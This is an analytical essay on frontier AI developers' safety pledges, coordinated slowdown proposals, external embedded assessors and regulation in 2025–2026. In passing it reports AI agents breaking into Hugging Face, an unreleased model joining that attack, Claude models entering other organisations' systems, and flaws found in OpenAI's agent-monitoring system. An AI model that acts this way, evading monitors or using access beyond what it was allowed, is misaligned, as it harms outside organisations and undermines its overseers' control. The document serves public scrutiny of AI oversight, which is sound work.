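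Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind the delay. It may still have held the price down, because Amodei's essay contained other news. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had built itself, with Claude's help, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell.

The delay also went beyond what version 3.0 of the RSP seems to require, if Anthropic had no significant lead at the time. Looking at the company's wider record, thezvi judges that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders could not have predicted this delay from the RSP, and cannot tell from it when the next one will come. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January, which Anthropic itself will judge.

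### Calls to slow down together

By mid-2026, people inside the industry were openly asking for a joint slowdown. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt development of the most advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken a different approach a day earlier, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

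A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its signatories included several OpenAI researchers. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said, more mildly, that developers "may have to pace" their work so that society had time to prepare.

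In September, Amodei took up the same phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

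Amodei also explained that he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so safety researchers could learn little from them. He thinks current models are worth studying closely and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By this reasoning, a pause had become much more useful by 2026, yet Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause about seven months before he published the essay.

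He proposed that each developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps, which does not by itself slow AI development.

His second essay, on 30 November, went further. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He asked for a law that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let regulators extend the wait. In the meantime Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. That is between a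 sixth and a quarter of the proposed legal wait, which gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sooner give up on superintelligence altogether than let it take away "humanity's control over its own future". They asked other developers to make the same commitment.

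OpenAI proposed two rules for the industry. One would limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. For the first threshold, the developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor what its models are doing. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal built on an essay from eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

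OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next words in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options. A lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation, and there is little room for dispute about the result if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way.

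But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer could also lower its model's perplexity by training on the test passages, so someone other than the developer would need to keep the passages secret. The proposal therefore needs the other tests OpenAI calls for, and those will be harder to agree on.

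In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares the essay's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that OpenAI has not named a limit. It has not given a perplexity score at which it would stop, or said who would judge whether humanity was losing control. The stop-and-assist clause is more specific because it gives a probability and a number of years. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

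OpenAI made one promise that people can check soon. It said it would publish its perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. If its competitors did the same, using a common test, the companies would have the start of a shared measure.

### Promises that depend on other companies

Many of the newer promises depend on what competitors do. Axios compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers would each score 3 points if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would get 0 and the other would get 4. Each developer scores more by racing, whether the other slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

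A promise to slow down only if the other company does is easier to keep, because the company making it never risks the score of 0. It is also worth less on its own. If both companies make that promise and neither goes first, both can race for years without breaking it. Anthropic's original RSP was worth more in this respect, since it could have required Anthropic to stop even while everyone else continued.

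The conditional promise becomes far more valuable when each company can see what the other is doing. Neither can then race secretly while the other slows down, so either both slow down, which is worth 3 to each, or both race, which is worth 1 to each. Both companies prefer the first outcome. The developers therefore need a way to check on one another more than they need further declarations of good intent.

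They would first have to agree on what has to stop. A ban on large pretraining runs would be fairly easy to check, because such runs keep huge numbers of chips busy in a few data centres for weeks, and the companies that supply the computing power could confirm that the runs had stopped. Reinforcement learning and small experiments are easier to hide. An outsider who only counted large training runs would have missed much of what OpenAI stopped in September. Evaluators working inside the companies could see more, as Amodei argues.

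The checks would also have to detect cheating quickly. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, a company that cheated undetected for two months might already have taken the lead.

Different rules would also help different companies. Under OpenAI's proposal, the leader might have to stop at a threshold while its rivals caught up, so a company that is behind may prefer it. Anthropic's waiting period would slow all the leading developers by roughly the same amount and leave their order unchanged, which gives a company in front good reason to prefer it.

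American antitrust law, which protects competition, is a further obstacle because competitors that agree to limit what they develop may be breaking it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage developers from working together on safety even when this would clearly do good. In June 2026 Felstead (2026) warned that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. The same problem could affect the stop-and-assist clause, under which one leading developer would agree to stop competing with another. Congress or the regulators could create an exemption, but they would need to word it carefully so that companies could not use it to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

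Even a perfectly enforced agreement between American companies could not last indefinitely. Amodei wrote that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete halt of that length could erase the lead, so the companies would probably refuse a longer one unless Chinese developers stopped too.

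## Promises to accept outside inspection and regulation

Developers that agreed to slow down together would need outsiders to check that each was complying. Since 2023, the largest companies have promised to let outsiders test their models, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let assessors work inside their companies.

### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

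*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments, by breaking the commitments into specific criteria and looking for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

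The study counts only what companies have disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. A detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also found that many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to say what would fulfil them, and that nobody had created a way to monitor them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index later graded some of the same practices, though not the pledges themselves. In its December 2025 edition, no company got higher than a C+.

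At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Even with that freedom, the promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

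In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute.

### From testing models to working inside the company

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models that a developer gave them shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, though some declined payment. OpenAI also reviewed and approved what assessors published, and its contracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

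Outsiders sometimes changed OpenAI's work under these terms. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be dangerous, to find out what a malicious user could do with them. It changed this test after outside reviewers recommended improvements, and explained why it rejected some of their other suggestions.

Outside assessors got more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let the nonprofit test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR could disclose private information only with the approval of the developer that provided it.

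That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's devices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it removed.

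METR and Redwood researchers also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spending a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such a small group could have made only limited use of full access in that time.

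On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four priorities and seven principles for such work. One principle was that developers should have time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public. This is common practice in computer security, where early publication can help attackers.

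Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to a rival. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

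OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever access their contracts give them.

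### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three study how AI models misbehave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means examining the inside of a model to work out why it behaves as it does.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
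| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

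The assessors will see much more than most earlier testers did. Apollo, for example, will get relevant code and training data, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

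This is still well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It hopes to do a longer study at OpenAI in 2027, so it had little to gain from understating its access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could put off anyone who wants to report a problem quietly.

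OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can publish what they learn and employees generally cannot, which is a fair reason to show assessors less, but Altman knew this when he offered "employee-like access".

A more serious gap, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual task is "less expansive". Transluce's planned follow-up may come closer to such a check, since it is supposed to include information on how test results affect model release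 decisions.

Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, a clear improvement on 2025, when assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI can still ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but they can tell readers if this affected their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models matters more, because an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

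If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI makes the initial decision on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

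Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will pay only for computing, equipment and a workspace, but OpenAI vets the individuals Transluce sends. Goodfire has a greater potential conflict of interest. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Helping OpenAI's researchers debug their models may well make those models safer, but it is a different job from inspecting OpenAI on the public's behalf.

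### Anthropic's first evaluator

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic has promised evaluators broader access than OpenAI has. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would have access comparable to an employee's, and could watch models being trained, talk to staff and study how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. But when it named Faculty, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. OpenAI's narrower terms are easier to judge because two of its assessors have published them in detail.

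Accenture, Anthropic's choice, also has a larger conflict of interest than any of OpenAI's nonprofit assessors. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture clearly fails to meet. Accenture has a reputation to protect and far more staff than a small nonprofit, but it could lose a valuable partner if it writes a critical report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

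Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic treats it as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than Apollo has at OpenAI, and less than Amodei promised.

METR, which has no such partnership, has separately reviewed Anthropic's internal data on the pace of its research. By October it was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems.

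Neither company's published terms let an assessor stop a model's release. OpenAI's SSC can stop one, and it will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which could make it less reliant on OpenAI's employees for information. One member, Paul Christiano, is well placed to use such reports, since METR began as a project of the research centre he founded. Assessors can also bring about changes without a veto, as METR and Redwood did when OpenAI changed its monitoring system, but those were technical repairs that OpenAI had every reason to make. An assessor who concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to sell can only say so, and at OpenAI the public version of the findings may omit the evidence.

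### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Accounts differ on how firm the promise on auditors is. CNBC reports that Trump "encouraged" companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI was firmer in November, saying it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that can hire and replace its own auditor can avoid the toughest ones, and the accord creates no public body to prevent this.

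OpenAI and Anthropic each already had a board committee on safety. At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, such a committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace. Those directors could give a useful warning but would find it hard to insist on anything.

Trump had said he would put someone in charge of overseeing the accord, and in early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as partly fulfilling the accord. thezvi accepts that they may, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, and worries that the company is replacing that pledge with the weaker one.

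The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the AI industry. The commission can compel a company to hand over documents, whereas an embedded assessor sees only what the company has agreed to show. But the commission usually deals with competition and consumer deception, so it may not examine whether a model is safe to release.

### Support for regulation and opposition to particular laws

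Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that government regulation would be critical, and proposed an agency to license the most powerful AI models. The following year, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would.

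Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish unsafe practices before they had caused harm. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. If he had signed it, outside audits would already have been compulsory for large developers in California when the first of them promised to embed assessors.

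A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI argued that overlapping rules would waste effort, which is a reasonable concern. It asked California to treat a company as complying if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, but both of these were voluntary.

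In August 2025, OpenAI also used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, because Encode had supported his case in court. That would explain questions about Encode's donors better than questions about legislation.

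### Money in elections

OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates). The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It says it wants a single national framework for AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress.

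Brockman has said he gives money to support policies that advance American innovation. A person can consistently want strong federal rules and oppose state ones. But until Congress passes a federal law, campaigning against state laws leaves developers with fewer rules, and politicians who see what happened to Bores may decide against sponsoring AI safety bills. Because the donation was personal, it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than Kwon's letter. Brockman later cancelled a planned second gift.

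Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. The group supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong ones. Anthropic said that AI companies had a responsibility to help ensure the technology served the public, and that opposing groups were already receiving large sums. Its spending is more consistent with its stated position on regulation than Brockman's is with OpenAI's.

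Anthropic might still benefit from the rules it supports. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture the regulatory process. On this view, Anthropic can easily afford lawyers and safety staff, so regulation would hurt smaller competitors more. Anthropic also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back its Chinese rivals.

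The details of SB 53 count against Sacks's argument. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic bears compliance costs that start-ups mostly avoid. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new of it. The position of Brockman's allies also suits large companies, since complying with one light federal law would be cheaper for them than complying with fifty state laws.

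The argument is stronger for outside inspection. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the main problem is who will pay them. If Anthropic and OpenAI choose the assessors, pay some of them and settle the terms of access before any law exists, lawmakers may later adopt those terms. Smaller developers would then have to meet inspection standards that their two largest competitors had written for themselves.
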